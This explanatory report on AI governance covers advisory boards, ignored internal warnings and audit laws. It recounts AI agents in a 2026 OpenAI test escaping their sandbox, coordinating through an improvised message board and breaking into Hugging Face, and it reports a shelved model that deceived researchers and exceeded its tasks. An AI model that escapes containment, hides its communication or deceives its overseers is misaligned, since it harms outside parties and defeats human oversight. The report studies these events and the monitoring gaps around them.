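In the trial, Smart Check did no better than the city's caseworkers, and bias returned in another form, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. The city abandoned the project later that year because of these results.

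The council had been right to worry about bias, but its warning did not stop the trial. The warning may have made the city check the results more carefully, though officials already had reason to be careful after earlier Dutch scandals over welfare algorithms. A successful trial would have answered only part of the council's objection, because good results can't settle whether a city should treat people who ask for help as suspects.

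### Advice that stays secret

Axon's confidentiality rules hid the board's most effective advice. Members could discuss a product once it was public, but not one that Axon never brought to market, so outsiders would usually not hear about it if the board talked the company out of a product at an early stage. The board wrote in 2019 that it appeared to have changed which products Axon developed, but readers could not check this.

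Suppose a board advises on 20 products. The company drops six of them because of the advice, changes ten and overrides the board on four, an override rate of 20 percent. An outsider who knows only about the 14 products that reached the market would calculate a rate of 29 percent (4 out of 14) and miss the six cases in which the advice had the greatest effect.

News coverage adds another bias, because reporters have little reason to write about a board that approves whatever management proposes. Such a board may do less good than Axon's did without causing a scandal. A handful of public cases therefore cannot show how often companies follow their boards' advice, or whether a typical board changes anything. The cases do show that an operator can ignore advice from a board it set up, and that pressure from elsewhere or a failed test can then lead it to reverse that decision.

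### Choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues set out five questions for a company that wants an ethics board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The three bodies that reviewed all kinds of AI projects answered these questions differently, except for whether their decisions were binding.

| Question | Google's council | Axon's board | West Midlands committee |
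|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise on applying Google's AI principles | Advise on AI products for policing | Recommend what to do with each project |
| Structure | Outside the company | Outside the company, with staff from a university center | Part of the commissioner's oversight of the police |
| Members | Eight outsiders | 11, later 12, outside experts | Academics, lay members, and police and commissioner's representatives |
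| Binding decisions | No | No | No |
| Resources | Unpaid members | Fees and staff funding from Axon | A secretariat but no budget |

None of these bodies could bind the organization it advised, so comparing them can't show how much a veto would have added. Schuett and colleagues describe problems that a veto would not solve. A board that oversees releases needs enough expertise and time to understand what it is reviewing, and part-time members may lack both. A company's other teams may also assess risks less carefully if they assume the ethics board will catch mistakes.

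They suggest that an ethics board could report to the company's board of directors, which can replace senior executives. Directors often work part-time and depend on management for information, so an independent source would be useful to them. But reporting to the directors works only if they care about the risk. At Axon, where investors had welcomed the drone plan, the directors might well have backed Smith.

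An ethics board could also be a trusted contact for employees who find a serious fault that their manager wants to ignore. Axon's board tried a version of this by making one member available to hear staff concerns. Without such reports, an outside board has to rely mainly on what management shows it.

### Ethics washing and early access

Critics call many advisory boards "ethics washing". Biddle and colleagues define this as signaling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. They judge organizations by their conduct because outsiders cannot observe intentions. On their account, an ethics office with sincere members who give thoughtful advice can still be merely symbolic if the rest of the organization does not respond.

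On one account, an office has real power if it helps the organization deal with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central to the work of other departments. Removing such an office would seriously disrupt the organization. Google's council clearly fails this test, and Axon's board seems to fail it too, since the company replaced it within about three months and carried on. Yet the board apparently influenced several of Axon's decisions before then. The test is better at identifying lasting power than at measuring whether a particular piece of advice worked.

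Defenders of advisory boards argue, in line with Aghion and Tirole's theory, that a company may tell its advisers more, and sooner, if they cannot block its plans. The experience of Axon's AI Ethics Board partly supports this. In 2019 the board reported that engineers had answered its detailed questions and that Axon had never refused a request for information. It considered early access essential because a company can change a design more cheaply before spending much on it. The members who resigned also valued being able to warn legislators about what police suppliers were considering.

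The board's lack of a veto may not explain why Axon was open with it. The members' promise of confidentiality may have mattered more, and there is no similar board with a veto for comparison. Boards without a veto don't always get early access. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) reports that British police forces often consult volunteer ethics committees only after investing a lot of time and money in a project. In June 2022, Axon also shut its board out of a decision the board particularly wanted to influence.

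Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board with other members, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because ethical advice isn't legally binding. A company could also sign a contract that requires it to bring any major change of plan to its board and wait 30 days before announcing it, without giving the board a veto. Axon had promised to consult its board, but the board had no way to enforce the promise. Under such a contract, Axon would have remained free to build its drones, and a month's wait would have done it little harm because they were years from completion.

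## Investigations of warnings given before failures

Axon's board gave much of its advice in private, but an investigation after a serious failure can make an organization's internal exchanges public. OpenAI has published a timeline of the weeks before its models attacked another company in July 2026. Public inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands reconstructed years of warnings about how officials recovered welfare payments.

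### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In mid-2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, and ran the tests in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the sequence of events.

| Date | What happened | How staff responded |
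|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
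| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | They took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents left the test environment again and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | None, because OpenAI had not noticed |
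| July 19–20 | Another alert led investigators to the agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The responders correctly identified the source and saw that the agents were using a message board. OpenAI describes what followed as advice from the on-call staff and does not say, in its account of that day, who made the decision. Alert fatigue may have contributed, but judging that would require a count of the other alerts these staff were handling.

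Stopping the test on June 27 might only have delayed the breach. Responders took an alert seriously on July 5, but they repaired a service without addressing the agents' tendency to look for ways out, and agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed. By then, two groups inside the company had seen the message board. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about it or what the agents' communication meant.

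OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) writes more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The account of May and June relies largely on OpenAI's own statements. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research sent three people to investigate at OpenAI's offices, but they concentrated on July 7 to 13, according to the text in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

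### Two employees' emails

On September 29 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to Business Standard's version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

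The Times had seen the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously. According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. This general assurance does not address what the executives told the two employees.

The warning was right about monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 percent more computing. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the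 breach. Someone would still have had to act on the page, and a working alarm had not stopped the test on June 27.

Pachocki's explanation is compatible with the executives' reported emails. A company that thinks a model is harmless has little reason to delay its release for monitoring. The employees could have changed that judgment only by showing what the model could do, and without monitoring they had less evidence of that.

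### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI sets out its decision structure in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, three bodies have a part:

- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and safeguards and recommends what to do.
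- The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
- The board of directors can reverse that decision or require a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

The advisory group has no veto. Company leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may decide without it. Under the framework's explicit terms, the group cannot "filibuster". The only binding check is a reversal by the board, which depends on the directors learning of a problem in time.

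This structure mainly governs the release of models, but the June warning concerned a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The decision therefore fell to whoever was on call. OpenAI did have an incident response plan. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes procedures for judging an event's severity and notifying the right teams, whether a monitor or an employee reports it. An outsider who read the framework in May would have concluded that OpenAI was ready for an alert like the one in June. In August, however, the company explained that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

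The board committee's known role in this case came after the breach. In July OpenAI (2026) said that the committee would oversee the company's review of it. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the division of powers may change.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

Two months after the breach, OpenAI acted on a warning from its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

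Better evidence may explain part of the difference. In June, staff had an ambiguous alert about unusual activity. In September, they had results from tests designed to find misconduct. But the June evidence was stronger in one respect, because it showed what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own systems. The biggest change was that people took such evidence more seriously, because by September they knew what it could lead to.

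OpenAI's published documents don't show that anyone gained a formal veto between June and September, but the company did change the default. On September 3 OpenAI described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for its Astra models, and in another September post it said it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the breach. Under a blocking evaluation, a model that falls short does not move to internal use unless someone makes the case for proceeding, whereas in June a test continued unless someone made the case for stopping it. It is unclear whether this process or the executives' own judgment stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

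Changes among OpenAI's safety staff do not suggest that the staff had gained power. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. Such a person can halt a project without persuading a colleague, but also has more reason to want it finished. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month, but the company disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

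Outside pressure had grown. After the breach, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Sabin reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The company was also preparing for an expected public share sale (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). It confirmed that it had shelved the model one day before it signed the White House accord. Another incident in September would have done OpenAI far more damage than it would have expected in June.

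OpenAI may also have given up less by heeding the warning. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it lost an upgrade but still had a new flagship to sell.

This pair of cases cannot show whether the evidence, the default, the pressure or the cost mattered most, because all four changed within three months. OpenAI's pause in August is also hard to interpret because it had more than one stated cause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down, the breach and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had set that level in advance, and the framework requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches it. If the evidence about Astra had come without the breach, the pause would have been a clean test of whether OpenAI follows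 its own framework. A later case may be more informative, for example if OpenAI holds back a profitable model after the investigations have ended and attention has faded.

Internal warnings also depend on employees being willing to give them. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the way the company handled and explained their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, OpenAI could record fewer ignored warnings in future only because its staff send fewer.

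### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years, so many more people had time to object. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' records with tax office data on their annual income. When the two did not match and the person could not supply old payslips, the government divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

This method creates debts for people whose income varies. Suppose someone earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives an income of $750 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the person appears to have received $325 too much each time:

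13 × 0.5 × ($750 − $100) = $4,225

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people. Some of them owed nothing, though other claims were wrong by less. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023.

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when a lawyer in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that calculating debts by averaging did not appear consistent with the law. In early 2015 the minister was briefed that the plan would need new legislation. Nobody had answered the legal objection, but the proposal that went to the cabinet for the 2015 budget did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary. The Department of Human Services, which would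 run the scheme, had assured its colleagues that it would not change how it calculated debts.

In January 2017, after a public outcry, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. The ombudsman can examine government departments and recommend changes but cannot enforce them. The Department of Social Services supplied its 2014 legal advice together with new advice, written that month, that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The ombudsman's report in April recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients but did not address whether the scheme was legal. The departments accepted the recommendations, which would make the review a success if it were judged by acceptance alone. But the government later cited the report to defend the scheme, and the royal commission found that the departments had misled the ombudsman.

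The tribunal that hears welfare appeals had more power, because its rulings bind the department in the case at hand. From March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department obeyed each ruling, did not appeal and kept using the method on everyone else. The rulings were private, whereas an appeal would have led to a published decision at a higher level. The tribunal's rulings were therefore only advisory for the scheme as a whole. Meta can similarly restore a single post after an Oversight Board decision without changing the rule behind its removal.

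In August 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the law did not support the method. The department never asked for a final version. After recipients brought legal challenges, the government consulted the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that debts based only on averaging were unlawful. The government stopped raising such debts only in November, when a court was about to rule, almost five years after the first legal warning.

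The Solicitor-General's opinion was still advice, and much the same advice as the department's own lawyer had given in 2014. The Solicitor-General had higher standing, but the approaching court ruling was probably more important, since officials could no longer keep the question away from a judge. This fits the theory of threats better than the theories based on information.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

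The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay entire years of childcare benefits, often over small errors. Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly toward a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensating these families in August 2017, but the first payments came more than two years later. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

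The Dutch case is also a reason not to trust binding power too much. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld a strict reading of the law under which a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error. The court had the power to stop the policy but supported it for years, while advisers without that power were right about it.

### How the warnings lost their force

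Several people at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening, but apparently nobody was responsible for combining what they knew. In Australia, one department was responsible for the policy and another ran the scheme, so each could treat the legal problem as the other's. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must join the response to such an incident and who may pause a test. The drawback of making one person responsible is that they will be blamed for needless stops as well as for missed ones.

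The on-call staff also had no agreed threshold at which a test had to stop. OpenAI says it is developing triggers based on severity, and a system that ends a test if nobody answers an alert quickly. A threshold would have helped less in Australia, where the law already set a clear one for the department. Officials avoided it by controlling who judged whether they had crossed it. A trigger therefore needs someone outside the project to judge whether it has been met.

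Deadlines made it expensive to heed the warnings. A delay has a certain and immediate cost, while the harm from going ahead is uncertain and may fall on others. Suppose pausing a test would cost a company $10 million, and continuing carries a 3 percent chance of an incident that would cost the company $200 million and outsiders another $300 million. The company's expected loss from continuing is $6 million, less than the cost of pausing, so it continues. The expected loss to everyone is $15 million, so it should have paused. A company that judges the risk correctly can still make this choice, and a clearer warning would not change it.

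Most of the warnings received a reply that ended the discussion. On June 27, the reply was that the test did not need to stop. In Australia, it was a new legal opinion or, for the one person who had appealed, a canceled debt. A better reply would state what would reopen the question. For example, the on-call staff could have let the test continue on condition that someone first made sure the agents had not taken control of any internal service. The agents had taken control of one the day before, but OpenAI did not find out until July 5.

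### The missing record of heeded warnings

All of these inquiries followed serious failures, so the features they found may be just as common where nothing went wrong. Suppose nine out of ten ignored warnings that preceded a disaster had no named owner. If the same were true of warnings that staff heeded, naming an owner would probably make little difference. If only three out of ten heeded warnings lacked one, naming an owner would look much more important. The inquiries can at best supply the figure for ignored warnings, and nobody has the figure for heeded ones.

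Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was. An alert that looks obvious in a timeline of 20 events may have been one of hundreds that month, nearly all harmless. If staff had stopped a test for every such alert, the company might have run very few tests, and the managers who demanded speed would have had reason to complain.

To compare heeded and ignored warnings, an organization would need to record each one when it arrives, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The record should include:

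- what the warning was, what evidence came with it and what it asked for
- who received it, who decided and by what date
- what the organization already planned to do
- what it did, with its reasons
- what happened afterwards, including whether the warning proved false

An outsider should choose which entries to study, because a company that chooses its own can present a few costly decisions, such as shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and leave out the rest. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers since 1976, which provides a partial model. But those reports are voluntary, so they cannot be used to measure how often pilots heed warnings.

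Even a complete record could not show whether a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed anyone. AI developers can get closer to an answer than airlines or welfare departments can. After stopping a test, a developer could copy the agents into a properly sealed environment, let the copies continue and count how many try to break out. If 30 of 100 do, the warning was probably sound. If none do, stopping may have been unnecessary, although agents that recognize the second environment as a test may behave better.

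## Vetoes and audit triggers in law and company policy

Australia's government lawyers and OpenAI's worried employees could warn but not stop anything. Two AI rules give a rough idea of whether compulsion would have worked better, because under both, organizations had to publish documents that outsiders can count. Britain made a voluntary standard mandatory, and New York City ordered employers to publish audits of their hiring software.

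### Britain's register of government algorithms

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools and why they use them. The government first issued it in November 2021 and publishes the completed records online. Taking part was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers made it mandatory across central departments, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The requirement covers tools that deal directly with people or significantly influence decisions that affect the public.

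| Date | Records | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 7 | Over two years of voluntary use |
| Early December 2024 | 9 | Ten months since the government announced the requirement |
| Mid-December 2024 | 23 | Criticism in the press |
| May 2025 | 59 | Officials had asked each department to list its tools |
| Spring 2026 | 125 | Departments had recorded every tool they had identified by March 2025 |

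The first three totals follow from Whittaker's timeline in *How is AI being used in UK government?*. The last two come from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) and *Designing transparency for government AI*.

Announcing the requirement had almost no effect. Departments added two records in ten months, slightly fewer than they would have added at the voluntary rate. Then in November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted to the Guardian that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough, and 14 records appeared on one day in December. Some were probably already in preparation, since a spokesperson had said more were due shortly. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement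 in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. Her team had to draw up a plan for working with those teams.

From mid-December 2024 to spring 2026, public bodies published about six records a month, compared with one every four months under the voluntary standard. The requirement probably explains only part of the increase. Of 36 records that the Government Digital Service described as recent in May 2025, ten came from local councils and devolved administrations, which the requirement did not cover. Publicity and practical help apparently prompted them to publish. Public bodies were also adopting more AI tools, so there was more to record.

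Departments decide which of their tools the requirement covers, and nobody has an independent list, so these numbers do not give a compliance rate. They also measure what departments disclose rather than what they do. *Working in the open* says that the Government Digital Service evaluated in March 2026 whether the records improved public understanding and trust. That is a separate question from whether any department changed or dropped a tool because it had to describe it in public.

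Australia also requires government agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, but it has no penalties for agencies that don't and no central register of the statements. In ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, researchers call the requirement toothless. Without a register, it is hard to find out which agencies have ignored it.

### New York's hiring audits

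As written, New York City's Local Law 144 looks much stronger. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law by having 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

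The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if the tool replaces human judgment or weighs more than any other factor in the decision, and the employer decides whether it does. If two companies use the same software and only one acknowledges relying on it heavily, only that company needs an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

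Publishing an audit could also be riskier than withholding it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the selection rate of each group by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but a low ratio on a company's website would help anyone suing it under other laws. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market did worse than this, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

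For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, and by November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a problem. Suppose in the example above another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would be 0.67, not 0.80.

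New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints to enforce the law, but 75 percent of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it.

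Although the law under review was binding, the Comptroller could only recommend improvements. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full (77 percent) and one in part. It agreed to better procedures but refused the work most likely to catch violators: looking for violations without waiting for complaints, studying why it received so few complaints, and fully investigating the 17 potential problems.

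Enforcement may now become stricter for other reasons. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. If many more audits appear in 2027 while the law's text stays the same, that would be good evidence that inspection matters more than legal form.

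### How an audit trigger works in the EU

An audit trigger needs a condition, someone to judge whether it has been met, and a consequence. Local Law 144 has a weak trigger because the employer judges whether the condition has been met. The EU's AI Act gives outsiders part of that decision.

One trigger in the EU AI Act is the amount of computation used to train a model. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. A developer that considers its model an exception has to make that case to the Commission.

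The other trigger depends on expert judgment, and leads from a warning toward compulsion in four steps:

1. A scientific panel of independent experts sends the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.
2. The AI Office may demand documents and information from the developer.
3. It may evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.
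4. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission may tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law uses the word "may" at every step, so each one is discretionary. The panel's alert is non-binding advice to the AI Office, which has the power to act on it. This should work better than advising a developer, because the AI Office loses no revenue when it delays a model. It could still fail if the AI Office is short of staff or reluctant to confront a large company.

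The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. The AI Office's first information requests belong to the second step, and a recall would be a far more serious test. The postponed duties on high-risk systems will not cover every AI agent when they take effect because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, an agent does not necessarily count as high-risk. Most of the Act's duties do not apply to an agent outside that category, although the developer of the underlying model still has duties of its own. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that occasional checks suit agents badly, because an agent can adapt and act in new ways after deployment. A trigger based on training compute cannot detect such changes.

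### Triggers that companies write themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes companies' own triggers partly binding because it lets the state fine developers for departing from their published frameworks. The law applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must explain, among other things, how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

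The developer still chooses the thresholds and may change them, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. The law therefore requires the developer to do what it promised, while the content of the promise is only comply-or-explain. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the promise vague. A company that writes "we will pause training if a model passes test X" can be fined for continuing to train, while one that writes "we will consider appropriate measures" probably cannot. The fine is also small for a company that earns billions, though a proven violation would bring bad publicity.

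A company can also separate what it must do from what it hopes to do. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law, separate from its older and more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy.

That older policy shows how a self-imposed trigger can work and how it can fail. Anthropic introduced it in 2023, setting capability thresholds above which models would need stronger safeguards and promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, it released the model with the stricter safeguards. No outsider forced Anthropic to add them, so the threshold seems to have changed what the company did. However, the safeguards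 were ready, so Anthropic could heed the threshold without giving up the release.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, the part that could have burdened it most. Time magazine reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it led in AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its executives argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. That argument has some force, because a company that stops may hand the lead to a less careful one. It also supports a law that binds every developer, because a promise that each company keeps only while the others do cannot restrain any of them in a race.

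### Access and publication without a veto

One arrangement between advice and a veto lets outsiders see almost everything and publish what they find, but gives them no power to stop anything. Six METR employees have worked this way at Anthropic since October 2026. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot block their reports but can require the evaluators to remove sensitive information. Anthropic wants such evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess, and says it aims for them to understand its systems as well as it does.

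Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for having evaluators work inside a company. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such tests could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. They also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all its systems or how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June might have seen the alert about the message board and objected when the test continued, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop it.

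The first report under the new arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it. This improves on METR's June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose readers could not tell what OpenAI's lawyers had changed. But the arrangement is still limited, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, and METR says much of that evidence could be read in more than one way.

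OpenAI's version is narrower. On September 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, instead announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with an agreed scope. The protocols cover a secure workspace, conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication timing. OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

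- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it lists four questions, including whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control and whether they do so when OpenAI uses them internally. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will look at how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

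NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but credits the company with choosing credible evaluators without being forced to. Both points bear on how far voluntary access can be trusted, because OpenAI went further than any law required but also cut back its own promise within about two months without any penalty. Since the pilot lasts only six weeks, the company could cut back again each time it decides whether to renew.

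### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would take such decisions away from companies. Leading developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

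The waiting period is an audit trigger that also imposes a pause. It would give evaluators time to find a fault before a flawed model could affect its successor, without anyone having to prove danger first. The power to block training is a true veto, and its value would depend on who held it and what evidence they needed to use it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The worry is reasonable, because compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Assessments that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $500 million. Established developers could welcome such a law for that reason alone.

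The objection is weaker against rules that apply only to frontier developers, as Amodei's would, since most start-ups would be exempt. But a start-up that wanted to reach the frontier would face the cost just as it became a serious competitor. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by having the government pay for the evaluations. The rules could make AI safer even if Anthropic benefited from them, so Sacks's charge is best treated as a reason to examine who would write the thresholds.

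### What vetoes cost, and what ignored advice costs

A veto sometimes stops work that was safe. When binding flags stopped AI agents from carrying out planted attacks, for instance, they also stopped a few harmless tasks. But a veto changes the outcome only when the operator would otherwise have gone ahead, so the number that matters is how often overridden warnings turn out to be right. If *p* is that share, *H* the harm that follows when the operator ignores a correct warning, and *D* the cost of a stop, a veto is worthwhile when

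*p* × *H* > *D*

If a stop costs $10 million and the harm would cost $500 million, a veto pays for itself as long as more than one in 50 overridden warnings is right. If the harm would cost only $20 million, more than half must be right. An operator that is good at telling sound warnings from false ones overrides mostly false ones. This lowers *p*, the share of overridden warnings that are right, so a veto over that operator would do little except cause delay. Nobody has measured *p* for AI developers, but the calculation suggests reserving vetoes for severe or irreversible harm and leaving the rest to advice.

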